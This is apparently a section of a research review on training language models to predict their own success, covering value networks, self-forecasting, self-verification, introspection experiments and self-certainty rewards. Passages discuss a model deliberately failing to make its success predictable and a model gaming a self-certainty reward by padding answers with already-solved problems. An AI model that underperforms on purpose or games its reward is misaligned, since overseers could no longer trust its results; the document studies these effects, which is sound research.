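Cobbe and colleagues found that this method learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Performance suffered when auxiliary phases were too frequent, which they attributed to interference that remained despite the KL term. A single-network version did almost as well, provided the value loss could not change the shared weights during the policy phases. The timing of the value updates therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of networks.

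Learning to forecast reward through shared weights can also hurt an agent's performance on new levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to go right. The agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, discounted slightly for each step taken. With the discount Cobbe and colleagues used, the opening positions are worth 9.76 and 9.51. An agent can forecast this difference only by memorizing something like the colour of the background, which doesn't help it play.

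Raileanu and Fergus's remedy, DAAC, gives the value function its own network. The policy network learns to predict the advantage instead, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less than the value on how long the level is. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new ones, with ten runs per method. The scores below are relative to PPO.

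| Method | What the policy network also learns to forecast | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | value, throughout training | 100 | 100 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient | value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | advantage, throughout training | 131.0 | 162.3 |

Phasic Policy Gradient scored higher on the training levels and DAAC scored higher on the new ones, each by about four or five standard errors. Adding a penalty for features that reveal how far the agent has got in a level raised DAAC's score on new levels only slightly, to 163.7.

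DAAC succeeded partly because its policy network predicts advantage rather than value. When Raileanu and Fergus kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict value, the agent did worse on new levels. They also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate value predictions generalized better. This is weaker evidence, because training on more levels both improves generalization and makes values harder to memorize.

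Training a language model to predict its own success could have a similar effect. The model might estimate its pass rate from a problem's length or its resemblance to problems from a particular competition, and features that detect these cues may not help it solve problems.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what the actor and critic learn when they no longer share features. Compared with the features of a shared network, the actor's held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's held 35% more. This fits the Ninja example. But information about value rose in both networks, by 37% in the actor. Predicting value and choosing actions therefore seem to need some of the same information, which may be why earlier studies disagree about whether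 value training helps the policy.

Garcin and colleagues also found that a critic with its own network still influences the policy. The training program uses the critic's forecasts to calculate the policy's updates, which tends to push the policy towards behaviour that makes the critic's task easier. Separate weights therefore block interference, but a forecast can still change the policy if the training program uses it.

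The same problem occurred with language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used PPO to train models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It gave the value function a separate network as large as the policy, because value updates to a shared network partly destroyed the pretrained policy early in training. The reward already included a KL penalty.

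A full-sized value network became common in this kind of training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes PPO's value function as an additional copy of the model. GRPO then replaced the value function with the average reward across a group of answers to the same prompt. Training a reasoning model to forecast its own pass rate brings back a task that developers moved to a separate network and then dropped.

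### Forecasts under a separate prompt

Kim and colleagues put the task back on shared weights with their method, MAPR, in which the model forecasts its pass rate, solution length and useful concepts under a separate prompt. The pass-rate forecast is a whole number of eighths. Each forecast's reward is the average of the pass-rate score and two other parts:

- The length part is 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest right solutions, and 0 otherwise.
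- The concept part is the share of the mathematical ideas named in the forecast that appear in more right attempts than wrong ones.

The table gives the average percentage of single attempts that were right on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO | GRPO with MAPR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 55.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 |

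The gains also appear on a benchmark larger than the competitions, which have 30 or 40 problems each: the 4B model's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.5% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Across the 18 comparisons behind the table, accuracy fell only for the 4B model on Minerva, and the drop was small.

The gains were smaller in other settings. MAPR raised the average over four mathematics benchmarks from 32.3% to 34.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.8% to 35.4% for Gemma 2 9B. After training on mathematics, the 14B model scored about one point higher on logic and science tests and half a point higher on code. Kim and colleagues also combined MAPR with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. The individual scores for Qwen3-8B average 53.3% with DAPO alone and 55.9% with DAPO and MAPR together.

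These results show no sign that forecasting harms the solver. One reason may be that GRPO rescales the rewards for each task separately, so forecasts and solutions get advantages of similar size whatever the scale of the original rewards. This makes the forecasting gradient less likely to overwhelm the solver's, as it does in the two-weight example.

### How much comes from forecasting the pass rate?

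MAPR also trains the model to name useful concepts, which could explain much of the gain. Kim and colleagues gave concepts predicted by the MAPR model as hints to an 8B model trained with plain GRPO. The 8B model's average rose from 51.2% to 54.1%, nearly two-thirds of the way to MAPR's 55.7%. Giving the MAPR model its own concepts as hints did not change its average, perhaps because it already used them when solving problems.

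But the hints may have been unrealistically good. Kim and colleagues chose concepts with high concept rewards, and computing that reward requires knowing which attempts were right. If they computed it on the test problems, they used the correct answers to choose the hints.

They also trained models with each of the three rewards alone and report that the combination did best overall. So forecasting the pass rate doesn't seem to account for the whole gain.

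Another experiment changed only how steeply the pass-rate reward falls with error. A forecast off by one eighth scores 0.56 in the standard version, 0.52 in a slightly stricter one, and 0.61 in a more lenient one.

| Pass-rate reward for an error of one eighth | Qwen3-4B average | Qwen3-8B average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 43.7 | 55.4 |
| 0.56 (standard) | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| 0.61 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| no forecasts (GRPO) | 42.5 | 51.2 |

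The stricter reward removed most of the 4B model's gain but barely affected the 8B model. The small model may be extremely sensitive to this reward, though it is hard to see why such a slight change would matter so much. The other possibility is that results vary by several points between training runs, which would make the 7-point gain uncertain too. The spreads that Kim and colleagues report come from sampling a trained model 32 times, so they don't measure variation between runs.

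MAPR also gives the model extra practice. Each forecast contains about 2,300 tokens of reasoning, because the prompt asks for a detailed, step-by-step justification. MAPR still beat GRPO at equal running time, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. But other kinds of reasoning about the same problems might have helped just as much. One could test this by scoring each pass-rate forecast against the pass rate of a different, randomly chosen problem. If the gain remained, accurate forecasting could not be its cause.

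The forecasts also provide a training signal where plain GRPO has none. For example, if all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, a forecast of 0 still gets a higher reward than a forecast of one half. MAPR's smaller gain over DAPO, which doesn't update on such problems, fits this explanation, but other differences between the algorithms could also be responsible.

Kim and colleagues argue that better self-prediction directly improves performance. They compared versions of the model saved every 20 training steps and found that accuracy rose more steeply with the forecasting reward than with the number of steps. They also used the same kind of comparison to split the variation in accuracy among the three parts of the reward and the number of steps.

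This evidence is only correlational, and the forecasting reward can rise just because the solver improves. Suppose a model always forecasts a pass rate of 7/8, predicts a length in the right range and names one concept that appears in all its attempts:

- If 4 of its 16 attempts are right, the three parts score 0.06, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.35.
- If 12 are right, the same forecast scores 0.56, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.85.

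The forecast hasn't changed, but its reward has more than doubled. The reward would therefore correlate with accuracy even if forecasting had no effect on solving.

The timing of the improvement is similarly weak evidence that learning to predict success caused it. The MAPR model was overconfident at first, with forecasts above 0.8, and the GRPO model remained overconfident throughout. MAPR's forecasts then fell until about step 80 and began to follow the true pass rate, while its accuracy climbed quickly between steps 80 and 120. A third change, such as learning to write longer solutions, might have caused both the better forecasts and the higher accuracy. Predicted lengths also rose sharply as performance improved.

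### Learning to check answers

A model can also predict its success by checking a finished answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to do this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. This is a particularly clean test of shared weights because the models get no reward for solving problems correctly.

At each step, the model solves a batch of mathematics problems and a program marks the answers. The program drops problems that the model always gets wrong and builds a training set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then sees each problem with one of its own answers and is rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training to solve problems. They also combined the two tasks, either mixing them in every step or alternating between phases of solving and checking.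 The table gives average problem-solving accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Trained only to solve | Trained only to check | Mixed in every step | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, but their policies were very different, and they wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens after training to check and 4,458 after training to solve.

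Training to solve did less for checking, at least in the smaller models. Chen and colleagues had each model judge solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Untrained | Trained only to solve | Trained only to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to check answers also improves its solving, but training it to solve problems doesn't reliably improve its checking. In their 7B model, however, both kinds of training improved checking by about the same amount. That was the largest model they tested, so the asymmetry may be limited to smaller ones.

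The claim that training to check improves solving also needs a comparison with the untrained model, which the main results leave out. A separate test gives part of that comparison. When the 1.5B model answered MATH-500 questions by majority vote, it got 52.2% right before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. Both kinds of training helped only a little, and training to check helped at least as much as training to solve.

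*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores for the untrained 7B model from a 2025 study, which allow a rough comparison because the test settings were somewhat different. The untrained model got 73.8% on MATH-500, compared with 70.9% after Chen and colleagues' training to solve and 74.7% after training to check. The checker may have scored higher than the solver on this test mainly because training to solve was ineffective. On AMC 2023, the untrained model got 50.6%, and both trained models did much better, with 65.3% after training to solve and 59.7% after training to check.

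Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to detect its own mistakes while solving. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue them. The model trained to check recovered more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This is more direct evidence of a useful shared skill than a rise in average accuracy, because it shows what the model does better when solving.

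The comparison of mixed and alternating training resembles the one in Phasic Policy Gradient. For the 7B model, mixing solving and success prediction in every step lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points compared with training only to solve, while alternating them raised it by 1.4 points. The drop is weak evidence of interference between the tasks, because most of it came from AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, which together have 70 problems, and mixing raised accuracy by more than two points on the larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench tests.

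The 2025 study that Pan and colleagues quote introduced RISE, which also trains solving and checking together but rewards them separately. Compared with training only to solve, it greatly improved checking and slightly improved solving:

| Model | Solving, trained only to solve | Solving, RISE | Checking, trained only to solve | Checking, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
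| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Pan and colleagues' own method scores higher than RISE on both tasks, but it gives a single reward to the whole output, so its gains can't be attributed to shared weights alone. The reward is 1 for a right answer judged right, 0.5 for a right answer judged wrong, 0.25 for a wrong answer judged wrong, and 0 for a wrong answer judged right. This gives the model no incentive to fail deliberately, because a sure failure earns at most 0.25, while a model with chance of success p can earn an average of 0.25 + 0.25p by attempting the task and judging its answer wrong.

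Some transfer from checking solutions to writing them is unsurprising, because both require much of the same mathematics. But a model may be able to forecast its pass rate from little more than a problem's topic and length, so learning to forecast won't necessarily help it solve problems as much as learning to check does.

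## Does a model trained to predict itself become more predictable?

Suppose a model that continues number sequences gives an even number 60% of the time, and its forecasts of whether its own number will be odd or even are right 60% of the time. After training, the forecasts are right 90% of the time. The model may have learned which sequences lead it to give an even number, or it may now give an even number 90% of the time and always forecast "even".

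Only the first kind of improvement requires learning about the original behaviour, because the second comes from a change in the policy. In this example, the two can be told apart by the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. It stays at 60% if the model has learned about its behaviour, but rises to 90% if the behaviour has become simpler. In practice, both can happen at once, and behaviour can become easier to predict in ways that don't make a constant guess more accurate.

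### Predicting a single answer

Much of the research on this question uses a method from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They ask a model about some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model must predict this without writing out any reasoning first. They then run the model on the prompt to find the correct answer to the question, and fine-tune it on about 30,000 of these question-and-answer pairs. On kinds of prompt not in the training data, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

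Binder and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's answers, predicted them 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. If Llama's answers had only come to follow a simple rule, another capable model should have been able to learn that rule too. Self-prediction training shifted Llama's behaviour slightly, so the researchers trained GPT-4o on Llama's answers from after the shift to give both models the same target.

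Llama also learned to forecast answers that it gave less often. When the task was to forecast the second character of the next animal it would name in a sequence, it learned roughly how likely each character was, although its training labels contained only the most likely one. The average gap between forecast and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider. The forecasts were also accurate for the second and third most common characters, which would not have existed if the model had collapsed onto one answer.

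In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues deliberately changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. The fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to other prompts. On prompts where the answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

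The new answers were also less varied, which could have made them easier to guess. To correct for this, Binder and colleagues dropped test examples until the most common answer was equally common before and after the change. The forecasts still matched the new behaviour better than the old. But this compares the model before and after the Claude fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the original self-prediction training narrowed the answers.

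A model may not need to inspect itself to predict its own behaviour better than outsiders do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better and that every model is most similar to itself. Either way, the model's forecasts would track real variation in its behaviour.

### Training on a record of tendencies

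Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies broader than a model's next answer to one prompt, such as how often it abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. Without training, what models said about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behaviour, across nine evaluations and 12 models. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions did just as well, at 0.28.

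They then tried to teach four models about one of their own tendencies, called the acquiescence gap, using yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behaviour. For a behaviour such as seeking power, the answer that indicates it is "yes" on some questions ("Would you like more influence?") and "no" on others ("Are you content with the influence you have?"). The acquiescence gap is how much more often a model gives the indicating answer when that answer is "yes" than when it is "no". A model that gives it 70% of the time on the first kind of question and 40% on the second has a gap of 0.30. A model that always says "yes" has a gap of 1.

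Blandfort and Pawar chose the gap as the target because it is barely correlated across models, so predicting a model's gap requires information specific to that model. A model could predict its raw agreement rate from general knowledge of AI assistants, since models tend to agree with the same statements.

In the main training set, a model saw several example questions and predicted how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The label was its measured rate of "yes" answers. Forty categories were kept for testing, and the behaviour was measured again after training. Drift is the absolute change in the gap on those categories.

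The table's other columns give correlations between the model's forecasts and its measured gaps. Even a perfect forecaster would score only about 0.98, because the measurements are slightly noisy.

| Model | Drift | Before training | After training, against its new behaviour | After training, against its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
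| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models became better at predicting their own gaps, but the training also changed those gaps. Llama's changed by about 27 percentage points, although it was trained only to describe its behaviour.

### The fixed-point problem

The training labels describe the model as it was before training. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.30, and fine-tuning teaches it to report 0.30 but also lowers the gap to 0.10. The model's report now matches its label but not its actual gap. A developer could measure the new gap and train the model to report it, but the second round might change the behaviour again.

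Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The process settles only when training on a record produces a model that still behaves as the record describes. This resembles a stable point in performative prediction, except that here the training itself changes the behaviour. They ran only one round of training, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds would converge.

They conclude that a model gets closer to a fixed point when its behaviour drifts less, and that the trained Llama's forecasts partly describe its old behaviour. If their figures are labelled correctly, they only partly support this. Qwen's forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. But Llama's forecasts fit its new behaviour better, even though a smaller sample made that measurement noisier. DeepSeek's behaviour drifted least, but its forecasts are the least accurate of the four models'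 on both measures.

A high correlation can also hide a shift in the model's behaviour. If training lowered every gap by 0.20, accurate forecasts of the old gaps would still correlate perfectly with the new ones, but they would be off by 0.20 in every category. A developer who wants to rely on the forecasts therefore also needs to know their average error against the new behaviour.

High correlations rule out one kind of simplification. If a model had started saying "yes" to everything, its gap would be 1 in every category, and a constant can't correlate with anything. So the behaviour still varied between categories after training, though perhaps in a more regular way.

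### Has the behaviour become more typical?

Blandfort and Pawar checked for this with a forecaster that predicts a model's behaviour using only the average measured behaviour of other models. If the forecaster's predictions improve after the model is fine-tuned, the model has become more typical, and this may explain some of the improvement in the model's predictions of its own behaviour.

They applied this control to DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias not used in training. The table shows how much each correlation changed after fine-tuning. "Rates" means the training labels described above. "Deviations" means labels giving the difference between the model's rate and the average rate of other models.

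| Model and training labels | Change in self-forecast | Change in forecast from other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma-4-31B, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Gemma-4-31B, deviations | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, deviations | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
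| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

With rate labels, controlling for how typical each model's behaviour became removes more than half of Llama's apparent gain, about two-fifths of Qwen's and three-tenths of Gemma's. It makes DeepSeek's gain larger, because DeepSeek became less typical. Blandfort and Pawar also trained Llama on properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama again improved on DiscrimEval, but almost all of that gain came from its behaviour becoming more typical.

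Gemma provides the best evidence that a model can learn something specific to itself. The Llama and Qwen rows are weaker evidence, because a reliability filter elsewhere in the study excludes both models' DiscrimEval results as too noisy to score. Subtracting one change in correlation from another is only a rough correction. The control would also miss a model that had become more regular in its own way, because it only detects behaviour that has become more like other models' behaviour.

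These experiments also don't show that a model's behaviour changed because it learned about itself. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples can change a model's behaviour whatever the labels are. Training a copy on the same questions, with the rates shuffled between them, would help to separate the two effects. If the copy's behaviour changed just as much, the change would have little to do with self-prediction.

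### Can an outsider predict the new behaviour more easily?

Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour better than the behaviour in its training labels. This could mean that its behaviour had become easier to forecast, or that the forecasts drew on the model's current policy. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in another task and tested which explanation was right.

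Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The training labels always described the original model's behaviour. A KL penalty limited the drift in the trained model's answers but didn't stop it. On questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The match rate was 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals of requests.

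Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the first trained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time. The first trained model had scored the same when explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier for another model to learn. When explaining itself, the first trained model was right about 88% of the time. The various kinds of behaviour also kept roughly their original shares, so the model hadn't collapsed into a single kind.

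This is the most direct test of whether self-prediction makes a model more predictable, and it showed no such effect. But it covered only training with a KL penalty, which may have prevented the simplification the test was meant to detect. The outsider also started as the same model, so it may have had an advantage that a different model would lack.

Another way to rule out simplification is to score the forecasts against a fixed record of the original model's behaviour, so that a model can't improve its score by changing what it does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would have changed its response. They then tested it on cases where a user had stated an opinion about a moral dilemma, which the training had not targeted. In every case, the untrained model predicted that its answer depended on the user's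 opinion. The trained model predicted this in 82% of the cases where the answer did depend on the opinion and 9% of those where it didn't.

So models can learn about their behaviour without making it simpler. In this experiment, however, that knowledge was not exclusive to the model it described. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen trained on the data about Llama predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Scoring against a fixed record also means that the forecasts may no longer describe the model that makes them.

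### Networks that predict their own activations

The clearest evidence of simplification comes from much smaller networks with a different target. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained classifiers to do their ordinary task and also predict their own activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally for each input. The training loss was

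(classification weight × classification loss) + (self-modelling weight × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²)

Both numbers in the second part depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activation easier to predict.

They trained each version ten times, then removed the outputs that made the self-predictions and measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means more weights near zero, so the network relies on fewer connections. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses.

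| Task | Spread of final weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | lower, mostly falling further as the self-modelling weight rose | lower, falling further as the weight rose | almost unchanged in most networks |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | lower, with no steady trend | lower, falling further as the weight rose | no improvement |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | lower, falling further as the weight rose | lower, falling further as the weight rose | slightly higher |

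The exceptions were the two smallest digit classifiers, with 64 and 128 hidden units. At the two highest self-modelling weights, they largely failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT estimates became meaningless. Self-modelling interfered with digit classification because these networks were too small to do both.

Premakumar and colleagues interpret self-modelling as a regulariser, meaning a training pressure that favours simpler solutions. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't account for the result. It would reduce the self-prediction error, because halving every activation and its prediction cuts the squared error to a quarter. But the network would then need larger weights in its final layer to classify with the same confidence, and the observed weights were more tightly clustered.

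It is less clear that the effect depends on the network predicting itself. The comparison networks had no second task, and many kinds of extra task can act as regularisers. A useful comparison would be a network that predicts the activations of a separate, frozen network. The predicting network would have similar extra work but couldn't make its target easier to predict. The digit classifiers could also have predicted themselves perfectly without becoming simpler, because the layer that made the predictions received the activations it had to predict and could have copied them.

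Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that self-modelling networks should be easier for others to predict, but their experiments measured complexity and didn't test this directly.

### Why success is a different target

A network can change its activations a great deal without changing its answers, so its activations may become more regular without hurting its performance. A language model can likewise become more or less likely to say "yes" without getting any problem wrong. But an answer key determines whether it has solved a mathematics problem, so it can make its success more predictable only by changing how often it is right.

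The training signal also differs. In the small classifiers, the gradient of the forecasting error flowed directly into the activations being forecast. When a language model forecasts its pass rate under a separate prompt, that gradient does not flow directly into the attempts being forecast.

Success may also be harder for a model to learn to predict. Binder and colleagues asked models whether their answer to a question would be correct, and most did no better than guessing the most common outcome. The same was true of several other properties, including the length of a response and the main character of a story. The researchers suspect that a model can simulate its next word internally but not a long response. If so, the correctness of a long mathematical solution should be especially hard to predict without reasoning first.

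Blandfort and Pawar found a similar limit. Fine-tuning Llama on properties of single answers raised its accuracy at predicting them from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19). They did not train any model to predict its own success. One evaluation measured how often a model was right in each academic subject, and the trained models showed no consistent gain on it. After training on rates, Gemma's correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.20 and DeepSeek's from −0.13 to −0.28. Models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so there was little specific to each model to learn.

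A model's success would become more predictable if its pass rates moved away from 50%. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its accuracy is still 50%, but the average of p(1 − p), the unpredictable part of the Brier score, where p is the pass rate on a problem, falls from 0.25 to 0. In the extreme case, the model deliberately fails every problem, so every pass rate is zero. Training that rewards only correctness can also make outcomes more certain, by making right answers more reliable.

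Kim and colleagues' Minerva results allow a rough comparison between their smallest model trained with forecasts and the same model trained without them. If a model either always or never solved each problem, it would solve no more problems in eight attempts than in one. Going from one attempt to eight added 22.7 points with forecasting and 17.4 without it, so the forecasting model seems to have solved more problems only some of the time. This is one benchmark and one pair of models, but it suggests that forecasting did not make success more predictable.

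## Do models learn to seek confidence?

Training can make a model more confident in its answers without making them more likely to be right. Confidence-seeking means choosing outputs because they raise the model's confidence, not because they are more likely to be right. A model can do this without intending to, as it can with deliberate failure.

Unlike a reward for accurate forecasts, a certainty reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and states those figures as its confidence. The table compares the RLCR reward from Damani and colleagues with a simple certainty reward, which equals the model's probability for the answer it gives.

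| Answer and confidence | Certainty reward | RLCR if A is right | RLCR if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| B, 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.64 |

RLCR favours whichever answer is right. The certainty reward favours A in both cases, and its preference grows with training.

He and colleagues use a standard formula for how a policy changes when training pays a reward and charges a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, and with each round starting from the policy that the last one produced, the probability of A changes as follows:

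| Round | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| start | 60% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

If A is correct, the model ends up almost always right on this question, but if B is correct, its accuracy falls from 40% to 0.1%.

Across many questions, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the initial favourite is right. If it is right on 60% of questions like this one, accuracy starts at 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and rises to 60%. If it is right on only 40%, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. A certainty reward can therefore raise accuracy without giving the model any information about which answers are right. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this kind of training helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence tracks correctness.

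### Early gains and padded answers

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* introduces Intuitor, a training method that rewards only self-certainty, and compares it with GRPO, which had the correct answers. Both methods were used to train Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

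| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, 10 steps | 75.8 | 59.6 | – |
| Intuitor, 10 steps | 81.1 | 61.8 | – |
| GRPO, full run | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Intuitor, full run | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Intuitor learned faster than GRPO at first, but all of its gain in mathematics came in the first ten steps. Its scores then slipped slightly while GRPO's kept rising. One would expect this if the reward mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured.

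Some of the early gain in other models came from learning to follow the prompt. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K; afterwards it scored 71.1%. The gain in programming is harder to explain this way, because the 3B model trained only on mathematics. Intuitor's developers think the reward encourages reasoning that the model can follow more easily, and they observed the model starting to reason in words before it wrote code.

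The clearest case of confidence-seeking comes from a test of how to compute the reward. In the offline version, a fixed copy of the original model scored every answer. After about 100 steps, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its outputs suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed.

Adding an easily predicted problem to an answer raises self-certainty because self-certainty is an average over tokens. For example, if a 400-token answer averages 20 and the model adds a 400-token problem that averages 26, the whole output averages 23, even though the extra problem doesn't help answer the question.

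In the standard online version, the current model scores its own answers. Training stayed stable in this comparison, and Intuitor's developers conclude that online scoring prevents the model from exploiting the score.

Other results suggest that it offers only limited protection. When the developers first applied Intuitor to Qwen2.5-7B, the model often solved the problem it was given and then started an unrelated one. It did this before training too, but training strengthened the tendency. The developers stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports more severe failures with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where Intuitor's self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero.

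How training uses the reward also matters. Intuitor samples several answers and reinforces those the model is most certain of. When its developers instead maximized self-certainty directly, by following its gradient through the model's token probabilities, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct optimization can sharpen those probabilities whatever the model writes, whereas Intuitor can only favour some of the answers it has sampled.

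Averaging certainty over a whole answer may be part of the problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* tested rewards that counted only some tokens. Rewarding certainty on the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast gains and then a large drop. Rewarding it on the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%. The paper's proposed method, SIF, compares answers at several levels of certainty and rewards one only if it beats most of the others at enough of those levels. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SIF averaged 39.2% across 12 benchmarks at the end of training, against 34.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint. With each of three models, SIF's final average was within 1.4 points of the average at its best validation checkpoint, so a better-designed certainty reward can at least delay the decline.

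### Why the gains run out

He et al. argue that all rewards based only on a model's own outputs strengthen its initial preferences. They prove this for majority voting, where the program samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. The probability of the most common answer then converges to 1 if the same answer stays most common and every update makes enough progress.

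The theorem's progress condition is too weak. It requires only that the probability rise at each step, and a probability can keep rising but level off below 1. The proof in the appendix rules this out by assuming that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

In practice, training can make a model converge almost entirely on one answer. On four MATH-500 problems, the most common answer initially made up between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps of training on each problem separately, it made up more than 98%.

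The theory is less complete for other rewards. He and colleagues only sketch a proof for rewards that rise with the probability of the output, and they leave self-certainty to a separate analysis. Self-certainty depends on how peaked the model's token probabilities are, whichever tokens it samples, so an improbable answer can still score highly. The same problem seems to apply to token-level entropy, even though their sketch includes it. The evidence that these rewards also sharpen initial preferences is therefore mainly experimental.

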